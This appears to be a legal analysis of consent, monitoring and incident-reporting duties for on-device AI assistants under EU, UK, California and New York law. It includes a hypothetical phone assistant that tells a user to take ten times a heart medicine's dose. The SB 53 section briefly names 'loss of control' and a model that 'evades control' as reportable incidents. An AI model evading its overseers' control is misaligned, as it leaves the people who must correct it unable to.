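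A company might argue that safety monitoring is strictly necessary for an assistant that the user requested. Regulators have read that exception narrowly. In 2012 the Board's predecessor decided that even a website's own aggregate statistics fell outside the exception, though it considered them low-risk and suggested that lawmakers exempt them. It is also hard to call the assistant's counts necessary, because it can answer questions without sending them. However, the Board's guidelines don't bind courts, and France's regulator already exempts some narrowly limited audience statistics.

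The AI Act doesn't override the consent rule. July's amendment repeats that the Act leaves the ePrivacy Directive unaffected, and the directive's Article 5(3) has no exception for companies with a legal duty to monitor. A provider of a high-risk system must therefore monitor it using data from people who agreed, which causes participation bias.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds requirements when the data are personal. It usually applies to an individual answer that arrives with an IP address, but it never applies to a truly anonymous total. Processing health data normally requires explicit consent. The amended AI Act has a new exception that lets developers process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. A company could use this exception to check whether its summaries stereotype Syrians, but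 not to search for wrong doses. The exception also doesn't remove the need for consent to read data from the phone.

A European Commission proposal from November 2025 could loosen the rules. It would move the rule on collecting personal data from devices into the GDPR and add exceptions for security and for aggregate measurement of an online service's audience. These exceptions might not cover counts of harm, because audience measurement tracks how many people use a service rather than how many it harms, and a model that runs offline may not be an online service. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by letting providers collect some statistics without consent to improve a service, if users can object.

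### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar scope but a 72-hour reporting deadline.

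SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 3-billion-parameter model would need over five quadrillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so phone models fall far short. The law does not exempt open-weight models, so the developer of a large enough one would have to report any incidents it discovered.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control. Wrong medical advice wouldn't qualify, even if it killed many people.

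### A phone assistant recommends a fatal dose

Suppose a Finnish company sells phones with an assistant that runs on its own small model. In early 2027 the assistant tells a user to take ten times the correct dose of a heart medicine. The user ends up in the hospital, and the company doesn't know about it.

Before the accident, the company could have tested the model on its own phones and recruited a paid panel. It could also have asked users during setup to share counts of flagged answers, with random noise added. Without users' consent, it couldn't have uploaded conversations or even a single yes-or-no flag. Suppose the user's daughter finds the answer on his phone and, with his permission, sends it to the company on 1 March. The company can use it because the user chose to share it, but must handle the health details under the GDPR.

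The company's obligations at this point depend mainly on what it promised buyers. If it sold a general assistant, the system isn't high-risk, and the AI Act requires no incident report, even if the user dies. The EU's general product safety rules might require one, because a manufacturer must notify authorities without undue delay once it knows that its product caused an accident resulting in death or serious harm to health. Whether bad advice from software is an "accident caused by a product" is open to dispute, so a cautious company would report the incident.

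The assistant is probably a medical device if the company advertised it as a source of treatment advice. EU medical-device law already requires a report within 15 days of learning about a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated. In this case, the deadline would be 11 March. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover such devices from August 2028. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the additional notification to breaches of fundamental rights.

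The company also has to find out who else received the bad advice. It can't search users' phones, but it could send an update that checks any saved answers locally, warns the owner, and keeps the result on the phone. Installing the update stores information on the phone, which Article 5(3) also covers, but there is a strong argument that a correction for a potentially fatal dose is strictly necessary.

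Before replacing the model, the company should keep an exact copy of it. For high-risk systems, Article 73 will forbid companies from altering a system during an investigation in ways that could obscure an incident's cause, unless they tell the authorities first. The AI Office can also order companies under its supervision to preserve data, but it can't recover conversations that existed only on users' phones.
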